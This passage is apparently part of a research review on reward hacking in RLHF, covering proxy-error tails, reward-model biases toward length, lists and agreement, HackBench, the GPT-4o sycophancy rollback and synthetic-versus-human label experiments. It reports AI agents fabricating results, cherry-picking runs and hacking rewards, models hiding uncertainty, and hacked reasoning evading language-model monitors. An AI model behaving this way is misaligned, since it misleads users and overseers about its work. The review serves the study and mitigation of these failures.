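| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.02% | 0.0036 |

Larger errors can have the same effect on the average while occurring less often, which lowers the KL divergence. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Even with β at 100, the last policy's penalty is 0.36 points against a gain of 3, and a policy with rarer, larger errors would have a smaller penalty. With the normally distributed proxy in the previous example, a gain of 3 requires a KL divergence of at least 3 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any light-tailed reward, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in average reward.

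The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. "Catastrophic" here also means only that the policy ends up no better than it began. This might not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the true reward to fall below its starting value.

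Kwa and colleagues found a similar division when they modelled optimization as accepting only answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with many samples. They assumed that the error in the proxy was independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the accepted answers returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy reward is likely to come from a huge error and ordinary quality. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average true reward keeps growing.

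Which mitigation looks good therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution. Capping each error at 10 would cut the last policy's gain from 3 points to less than 0.01, whereas a KL penalty of ordinary strength hardly affects it. In an experiment with normally distributed errors, a cap would have few extreme scores to remove. A cap also has a drawback when the true objective has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to consider huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

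To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling model. The small model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model, although its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. Training a language model to produce the best example they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

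This is fairly good evidence against extreme errors in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tail of the total reward measures the tail of the error only indirectly. Starling learned from preferences labelled by another AI system, so only the smaller model provides direct evidence about rewards learned from people.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward-model errors usually have light tails, something else must explain the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. In that case, training a policy toward overrated answers may favor ones with features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

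They give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. True reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal noise with variance 4, and for all others it is exactly right. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then has the following effect:

| Minimum proxy score | Share of answers accepted | Average true reward |
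|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

The average true reward falls because most of the highest scores belong to middling answers whose noise happens to raise their scores. Excellent answers get accurate scores, and few are good enough to score that high. The paper says the average tends to 0 as the minimum score rises further, but it tends to 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the noise were independent.

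A toy experiment that adds the same random noise to every answer would miss this decline. To reproduce it, researchers have to choose which answers get larger errors, and they would need to study a real reward model to make that choice realistically.

### Injected and natural hacks

Researchers can insert the misbehaviour itself into a record of a model's work instead of planting a flaw in the reward. Li and colleagues did this for HackBench, a test of whether language models can find the commands in which a research agent cheated. They first collected records from agents working on thirteen machine-learning tasks. When the instructions prohibited reward hacking, the agents rarely did it, and their hacks were of only a few types, such as inventing results or reporting the best of several random runs.

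To cover more types of hack, they drew up eight categories and had a language model insert commands that carried out the hacks into otherwise unchanged records, then edit the later computer output to match. Two other language models checked the results, and people settled disagreements between the models. The benchmark has 128 records with injected hacks and 41 with natural ones. Half of the records contain at least 264 commands, and in a typical record only one command is part of the hack.

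Eight language models then tried to identify the hacking commands. Li and colleagues graded them on a measure that combines how many of the hacking commands a model found with how many of the commands it flagged were actually hacking. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, and GLM-5.2 scored lowest, with 32.

Those scores are averages over all 169 records, with natural and injected hacks combined. About three-quarters of the records contain injected hacks, so an average of 65 is compatible with any score from 0 to 100 on the natural ones. HackBench therefore doesn't show how much detection differs between the two kinds, so it can't be used to adjust results from injected hacks.

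An injected command may be easier to detect than a natural hack because it doesn't fit the agent's plan, or harder because nothing in the agent's earlier reasoning leads up to it. Li and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the records before people audited them, so natural hacks that the model didn't flag are probably missing. The 41 natural cases may therefore be easier to detect than natural hacks in general.

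The way a hack arises could matter for other tests too. Yan and Hewitt point out that when researchers put a hint in the prompt to get a model to cheat, the model often mentions the hint in its written reasoning, which makes the cheating easy to spot. In their own experiments, both arms used the same prompts, and the hacking came from training. A language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacked answers on average. In the length task, the reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within the limit, even when the answer was three times too long.

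### Known mechanisms and unknown flaws

A planted flaw is most useful for checking whether a mitigation works for the reason its developers give. Suppose they claim that a length penalty cancels a reward model's preference for long answers. An experimenter can add a bonus of known size for every extra word, apply the penalty and see whether answers return to their length without the bonus. She can then reward headings instead of length. If the penalty reduces headings just as much, it may be working by slowing training in general.

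She also has to check the behaviour that produced the scores. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, the hidden score measures whether an agent allows itself to be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. A mitigation could likewise score well by accident.

Researchers can also use a known flaw to test methods for finding flaws. Yan and Hewitt gave a language model examples of answers and their scores, and had it guess what the reward favoured. They could check its guesses because they had written the reward's rule themselves.

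Planted flaws cannot show how a mitigation handles a problem that the experimenters did not think of. Keeping some flaws secret from the mitigation's developers makes the test harder to game, but someone still has to invent them. The experimenters also decide how much of the reward's error each flaw causes. A penalty that completely removes length bias would be valuable if that bias caused half of a reward model's mistakes, but of little use if it caused 2%. Measuring that share requires studying reward models trained on people's choices.

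## How learned reward models depart from human preferences

Length is the easiest bias to measure because a program can count the words. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three sets of comparisons. One set, from WebGPT, contained 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. The raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but when the reward model trained on those choices scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72.

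Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To see how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each band. In this comparison, 2% of the gain remained. Few of the old and new answers were similar in length, so they repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the new answers shorter, and 15% of the gain remained.

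Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer answer can contain more information, but the training record points to a fault in the reward model. It gave similar scores to the two answers in most pairs, and when the scores were clearly different, the longer answer usually had the higher one. In most of the pairs it got clearly wrong, the raters had chosen the shorter answer. Singhal and colleagues then removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation with length fell to −0.13, but accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The smaller size of the balanced training set may explain part of the drop, but the original model had apparently learned little about these answers besides their length.

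Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward longer answers, and some have gone too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on RewardBench 2, a standard set of test comparisons. For school mathematics problems, they collected correct solutions of about 170 words, incorrect ones of about 180, and padded versions of the correct ones of about 480. Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model ranks the correct solution above the incorrect one. An older model did no better than chance with the ordinary solutions but usually ranked the padded correct solution first. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to rank the incorrect solution first when the correct one was padded. A length penalty that works well against a planted bonus for length would make these models worse.

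### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Reward models may score answers with lists highly because better answers tend to contain lists. To separate a feature's effect on the score from that of the answer's quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so both versions had been through the same rewriter. They made 100 pairs for each of five features, scored them with four reward models, and asked three people to judge each pair.

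The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly agreed, with the models contradicting the human majority in only about 15% of cases. The models contradicted the majority more than half the time on jargon and vague claims. A typical vague answer said that exercise helps with weight and well-being without explaining how. On average, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices, so people slightly disliked the features the reward models favoured.

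All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany real expertise, and a reward model can learn to reward jargon even without the expertise. The collection combines several datasets, so some of its labels may not come from people.

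### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

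Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user than to a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the persuasive answers, because the corrections gave no explanation and each persuasive answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

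Similarly, crowdworkers without internet access usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. A reward model trained on more labels from the same kind of rater would learn the same mistakes.

The pressure to agree is also uneven across preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared chosen and rejected responses in three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A researcher who added a uniform bonus for agreement would therefore create a different problem from the one in these datasets.

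To isolate harmful agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer also reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on such a reward could therefore earn more reward by hiding its uncertainty.

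### Rewording without a change of meaning

A reward model should rank two answers in the same order after a harmless change to their wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 28 kinds of change to the comparisons in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from recognizing the format.

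Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model by the standard method. Paraphrasing the prompts and answers lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some, which could account for part of the drop. The full set of changes also included typing errors and misleading comments, such as "# bad" after each line of correct code. On difficult chat comparisons, these changes together lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, again close to guessing.

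A policy can exploit this instability without changing the content of its answers. Suppose that rewording an answer shifts its reward by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest-scoring of sixteen rewordings will be about 0.9 points above the average.

### Automated searches for unknown biases

These audits measured features that the researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead automatically generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, it identified six possible routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Training on data built from the discovered biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias, which suggests that at least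 some of the explanations were correct. But 50 pairs are too few to rule out many other flaws, since a flaw that affects 1% of pairs would be absent from such a sample about 60% of the time.

*UNMASK* (2026) searched the labels of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds that a response was preferred by up to 161. A reward model could therefore do well there by rewarding such refusals, even if it couldn't recognize a dangerous request. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was a significant predictor, but the labels may still contain cues that the search could not express.

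### Which errors better training could remove

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward-model errors to inconsistent human labels and to neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. Shortcut learning contributes mainly to the data-RM gap, the difference between the labels and what the model learns from them. WebGPT's raters only slightly preferred longer answers, for example, but the reward model relied mainly on length. A better model or more varied comparisons could correct this.

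Most reward model failures on reworded answers are due to the train-test gap, because those answers differ from the ones in the training data. Collecting labels on such answers should help, but optimization keeps producing new answers that differ from the training data.

Agreement with misconceptions belongs largely to the intent-data gap, since the raters themselves sometimes chose the false answer. Here a better fit to the data doesn't help. Suppose that two answers differ only in whether they agree with the user, and that raters choose the agreeing one 56% of the time, the largest effect of a single feature that Sharma and colleagues found. If raters choose an answer with probability p, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when its score exceeds the other's by

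log(p / (1 − p)).

If raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the reward model scores it 0.24 points higher. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the policy's odds of giving that answer by e^(0.24/β), or about 11 at β = 0.1. A policy that initially gave each answer half the time would then agree with the user about 92% of the time, even though the reward model reproduced the raters' choices perfectly. More labels would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not remove this effect.

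Some measured preferences are hard to assign to any gap. People liked lists both in the training data and in the controlled pairs, so a reward for lists is an error only if the developer wants something other than what these people chose. Other errors have several causes. Two of the reward models Fein and colleagues tested were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but trained differently, and they favoured wrong suggestions 31% and 58% of the time. Two Qwen-based models trained with the same procedure as the 31% model had rates of 24% (8 billion parameters) and 43% (much smaller). So both the base model and the later training seem to matter, although each reward model was tested on a slightly different set of questions.

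### Many small flaws at once

A learned reward model gives the policy many ways to cheat, unlike a planted flaw, which usually gives it only one. Fein and colleagues found errors related to length, doubt and agreement. They also found that all five reward models scored the same answer differently depending on its position in a list of options. The reward models also favoured or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between reward and a language model's style averaged only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

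Small flaws in a reward model can add up. Suppose ten unrelated features each add 0.3 points to the reward without improving the answer. An answer with one of them would be expected to win 57% of comparisons against an otherwise equal answer, and an answer with all ten would be expected to win 95%. A mitigation that completely removes one feature lowers this only to 94%. In a toy experiment where that feature was the only flaw, the same mitigation would have solved the problem.

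Correcting one flaw can also make another worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague claims and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had already favoured agreement less often than people did, so the training moved them further from human preferences. An experiment that plants only one flaw cannot show this side effect.

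### Errors that reward models share

Averaging several reward models removes only the part of their errors that differs. If each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the average of K models has an error variance of

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

In the earlier example of random noise, averaging five reward models with independent errors raised the share of proxy gain that was real from 67% to 91%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise only to 77%, and adding more models could never bring it above 80%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the models fully share.

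Real reward models may share errors for several reasons. They may learn from the same comparisons, as the four models in the study of lists and jargon did. They may also start from the same base model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) identifies pretraining as a source of bias. Fein and colleagues add that models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families generated many of the answers in widely used preference datasets, so reward models trained on different datasets may still learn to favour the same writing styles.

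All five reward models tested penalized expressions of doubt and sometimes favoured a user's wrong suggestion, although they came from three developers. Their length biases differed in direction, so averaging an older model with a newer one might cancel part of that error. A toy experiment with independent errors would therefore overstate how much averaging reduces sycophancy, but might be a fair guide to how much it reduces length bias.

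### Disagreement with a pattern

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things. Suppose that 60% of a company's users want short answers, 40% want detailed ones, and each user always chooses the kind they want. The labels will favour short answers 60% of the time, just as they would if every user wanted short answers but chose the wrong one by mistake 40% of the time. A standard reward model learns the same score difference in both cases, 0.41 points. At β = 0.1, a policy that started by giving short answers half the time would end up giving them 98% of the time.

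If the disagreement is random error, this is close to the right result for everyone, but if it reflects different tastes, 40% of users almost always get the answer they didn't want. Collecting more labels or averaging more reward models doesn't fix this, because the data don't record who made each choice. Reversing gold labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did, reproduces only the case of random error.

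Reward models can match how often people prefer flattery overall but still be poor at predicting when they prefer it. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate. Yet the models contradicted the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with about 50% for random choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that the tendency to favour agreement depends on the subject, the validity of the claim, the user's openness and how the labels were collected.

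### Flaws that appear only under optimization

Auditors usually test a reward model on answers that ordinary language models produce. Optimization favours rarer answers, and Wang and colleagues note in their survey that superficial features can dominate the scores of those answers.

Suppose that one answer in 100,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates by two points. An audit of 5,000 answers has only a 5% chance of including one. But the exact solution at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^20, or about 485 million, so nearly every answer would contain the phrase. Actual training can reinforce the phrase only after the policy produces it. If the phrase stayed equally rare during training, it would have about a 47% chance of appearing in 64,000 sampled answers. Two runs with identical settings could therefore end very differently, and a single successful run would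 be weak evidence that a mitigation works.

Different ways of optimizing can also expose different errors. Sharma and colleagues measured how often models repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. They did so less often when the Claude 2 reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. The two tests started from different models, so the method of optimization may not be the only cause of the difference. A researcher who had run only the first test would have concluded that optimizing for this reward model's scores reduces this form of sycophancy.

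### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found it excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

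OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

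Before release, the update passed through several checks:

- **Test sets:** Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- **User trials:** A small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.
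- **Expert testers:** Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials were a weak check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings increases flattery, which then raises the ratings in the trial. A gold reward model that shares its proxy's weaknesses hides damage in the same way. Thumbs-up ratings may also favour agreement more than paid comparisons do, because the rater is often the person the model is agreeing with, whereas the crowdworkers in the test of misconceptions were judging answers to someone else.

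The account doesn't show how much the new signal contributed, since it describes no version of the update trained without that signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a broader explanation, that no single default personality can suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. The company also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to the extract in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

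### How synthetic rewards compare

Gold-model experiments reproduce more of these properties than experiments that plant one flaw in the reward, but neither design usually includes raters with different preferences. The table describes the usual version of each design, and researchers could add some of the missing properties.

| Synthetic reward | Many small flaws | Shared errors | Patterned disagreement | Flaws that emerge under optimization |
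|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model with exact labels | Yes, because the proxy imitates the gold model imperfectly | Often, but errors shared with the gold model stay hidden | No, one model makes every judgement | Yes, if the gold model can detect them |
| Gold model with randomly reversed labels | Yes, plus random label errors | Often, especially if the proxies learn from the same labels | No, the reversals follow no group or taste | Yes, if the gold model can detect them |
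| Rule that contradicts the task | No, usually one | Only if several rewards contain the same rule | No | Rarely, because the conflict exists from the start |
| Flaw limited to the highest scores | No, one region of bad scores | Only if several rewards contain the same flaw | No | Yes, by design |
| Independent random noise | No, the noise follows no feature of the answer | No, unless researchers make the noise correlated | No | Not with normal noise; heavy-tailed noise can erase the gains |

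## Experiments repeated with synthetic and human feedback

The most direct way to find out whether a synthetic result carries over is to run the same experiment with both synthetic and human feedback. Few researchers have done this. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) did it with language models, and *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) did it with a simulated figure learning to walk.

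### Training and judging with both kinds of rater

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap simulator to help researchers choose which training methods to try with human feedback. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions using 10,000 examples. This starting model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Simulated raters and crowdworkers separately picked the better answer in each pair.

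The researchers used several methods to train the model on each set of labels. They measured how often each trained model beat Davinci003, an OpenAI model of similar quality, on 805 other instructions. Simulated raters judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels.

The simulated raters were 13 combinations of a language model and a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained. One told GPT-4 to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. The researchers also reversed 25% of the training labels at random.

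The researchers recruited human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with them most often on a set of test questions. They later dropped one rater whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Dropping this rater was probably sensible quality control, but it also made the human labels slightly more like the simulated ones.

### Four methods behind the ranking

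The win rates from the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.98. The paper describes comparing eleven systems, but its table gives both win rates for only ten, and the 0.98 comes from those ten. The researchers had not trained four of them (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA 7B), so only the judge changed between the two halves for these four. They include the best and worst systems by a wide margin, which almost any competent judge would have ranked correctly. Without them, the correlation across the other six is 0.94.

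Two of those six learned only from example answers, one from 10,000 and the other from 52,000. They used no preference labels, so they too were the same models in both halves. The researchers trained the other four methods on both kinds of label. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with a KL penalty. Best-of-1024 is best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers. Expert iteration trains the model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects. Binary FeedME uses no reward model and trains the policy to imitate whichever answer the rater preferred.

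The table shows how much each method changed the win rate relative to the starting model, which won 36.7% of comparisons judged by simulated raters and 44.3% of those judged by people.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges (percentage points) | Human labels and judges (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

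The four methods rank in the same order in both columns. A random order would match one time in 24, so this is moderate evidence that the simulator can rank methods. The differences have standard errors of roughly 2.4 points, so some of the human order is uncertain. The simulator was less reliable at predicting whether a method helps at all. Expert iteration gained five points in simulation but showed no clear gain with human feedback, and Binary FeedME looked harmless in simulation but made answers worse with human feedback.

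Dubois and colleagues didn't test two other methods with human feedback because those methods had performed poorly during development. The experiment therefore can't show how often methods that work with people fail in simulation. A developer needs to know this before using a simulator to discard mitigations. Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, tied with PPO in simulation but also has no result with human feedback.

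None of the four methods was designed to reduce reward hacking. PPO's KL penalty comes closest, but the comparison didn't include PPO without it. The correlation is evidence about ranking training algorithms that differ by several points, but two versions of a length penalty might differ by much less.

### Noisy raters and overoptimization

The most useful result for work on reward hacking came from varying the optimization pressure. Dubois and colleagues ran PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration with labels from humans, from the 13 simulated raters with reversals, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. With both the human labels and those from the 13 raters, the win rate rose and then fell as proxy reward increased, much like the gold-model curves.

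Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt produced no decline. The prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, roughly two-thirds of the time, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Its labels also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO, so a developer who relied on this prompt would have chosen the wrong method and trained it for too long.

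The prompt's judgements differed from people's in consistency. The researchers measured this by counting how often one judgement of a pair disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, no reversals | 0.26 | No |
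| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

In another best-of-n test, adding reversals to the single GPT-4 prompt also seemed to produce overoptimization. The reversals therefore mattered more than the variety of raters, although the decline was strongest when both were present.

Adding random noise to a finished score flattens the curve without making it fall, as the earlier example with normally distributed noise showed. Noise in the labels has a different effect because the reward model learns from it. Suppose that answers with a useful feature win 90% of comparisons. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers this to 70%, which halves the feature's lead over an even split. In some samples, answers with a useless feature also win more than half the time by luck, and the reversals don't shrink those leads. The reward model would need about four times as many comparisons to distinguish the useful feature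 as clearly. With the same number, it gives more weight to accidental patterns, which a policy can learn to produce.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. With 30% of the training labels reversed, the policy moved further from the reference policy, and its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% with clean labels.

The simulator matches people partly because it was tuned. Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that caused overoptimization; 17.5% did not. Labels from the 13 simulated raters led to a decline with the reversals but not without them, and human inconsistency lies about halfway between the raters' inconsistency in those two cases. Inconsistency alone therefore would not have predicted the result with people, and the researchers credit it with only part of the effect. Human choices may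 also be harder for a 7-billion-parameter reward model to learn than GPT-4's choices.

Behaviour can also differ when the curves look similar. Under best-of-n, answers grew to about the same length with either kind of label. Under PPO, average answer length fell from 683 characters at step 40 to 624 at step 80 with human labels, but rose from 638 at step 20 to 863 at step 80 with simulated labels. A length penalty would therefore have had more to correct in the simulated runs. Those runs used a weaker KL penalty, which may explain some of the difference.

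### Why realistic labels trained a worse model

Dubois and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to judge PPO models trained on synthetic labels. The model trained on the 13 simulated raters' labels, some of which were reversed, won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the starting model's 44%. The model trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%.

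Simulated raters scored PPO ten points above the starting model, but the gain disappeared when people judged the best PPO model from the simulation. When the researchers repeated the training with human labels, PPO gained eleven points, so the method's benefit carried over even though that particular model's did not. A mitigation could behave the same way. A developer may have to repeat the training with human labels to get its benefit, and a poor human rating for the model trained in simulation wouldn't prove that the mitigation fails.

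The reversed labels partly explain the poor result. They reproduce the inconsistency of human raters, but they also remove information that would have made the model better. Researchers comparing methods may want that inconsistency, but a developer training a model for release would rather have clean labels.

The human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's and still trained the best model, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The simulated raters' preferences also differed somewhat from people's. The majority choice from four simulated judgements differed from the majority choice from four human judgements in 35% to 38% of pairs for the 13 raters, and in 33% for the GPT-4 prompt. A policy trained on human labels could learn the preferences of the crowdworkers who would later judge it.

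Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found a much smaller difference between human and synthetic labels. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning, using labels either from people or from a larger PaLM 2 model. In summarization, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. AI labels worked better for avoiding harmful replies, with raters judging 88% of replies harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels.

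To reduce noise, Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the labelling model in both orders, averaged the results, and kept its degree of preference instead of forcing a choice. Their experiment suggests that clean synthetic labels can predict the direction and size of the gain from reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether the two policies would have peaked at the same point, and the agreement between GPT-4 and human raters in AlpacaFarm is a reason not to assume they would.

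### Simulated walkers

Metcalf and colleagues trained a two-legged figure in a physics simulator to stand, walk or run, using comparisons between short clips of its movements. Researchers in this field usually label such comparisons with a program that adds up each clip's reward under a hand-written function and marks the clip with the higher total as preferred.

For the human version, 50 people voted on each pair of clips and the majority decided the label. Both versions trained for 500,000 steps and received ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs, the last at step 190,000. The researchers scored each policy by the hand-written reward it earned, as a fraction of what a policy trained directly on that reward earned.

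| Task | People, up to step 190,000 | Program, up to step 190,000 | People, after step 190,000 | Program, after step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The average scores were almost the same until the last round of feedback and then diverged, most in the standing task. Metcalf and colleagues explain that people find it harder to guide the figure once its movements are close to the target. The reward model then learns little about the differences that matter most in the rest of training.

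The policy trained on human labels did better at first. After the first round, when both versions used the same clips, it scored 0.87 at walking, while the policy trained on the program's labels scored 0.69. The researchers suggest that ties were responsible, since people could rate two nearly random movements as equally good, while the program always picked a winner.

Some of the data don't fit this account well. Agreement between raters rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It should have fallen if the later choices had become harder. In the standing task, the human and synthetic labels also matched slightly more often in the last rounds, although the policies then diverged.

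People may instead have agreed on something the hand-written reward doesn't measure. The same reward function supplied both the synthetic labels and the final scores, so the scoring favoured the policy trained on synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues didn't ask people which of the finished policies moved better. In their example, a figure trained to walk from human labels has both feet off the ground at one point, so it was running. People may have liked the movement or not noticed that it wasn't walking, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

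Alternatively, the lack of new labels may have mattered more than the quality of the old ones. For the last 62% of training, the policy optimized against a fixed reward model, which gave it time to find errors that had made little difference before. Collecting human labels throughout training would help separate these explanations. If the gap closed, the fixed reward model would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the difference between human judgement and the hand-written reward would be a better candidate.

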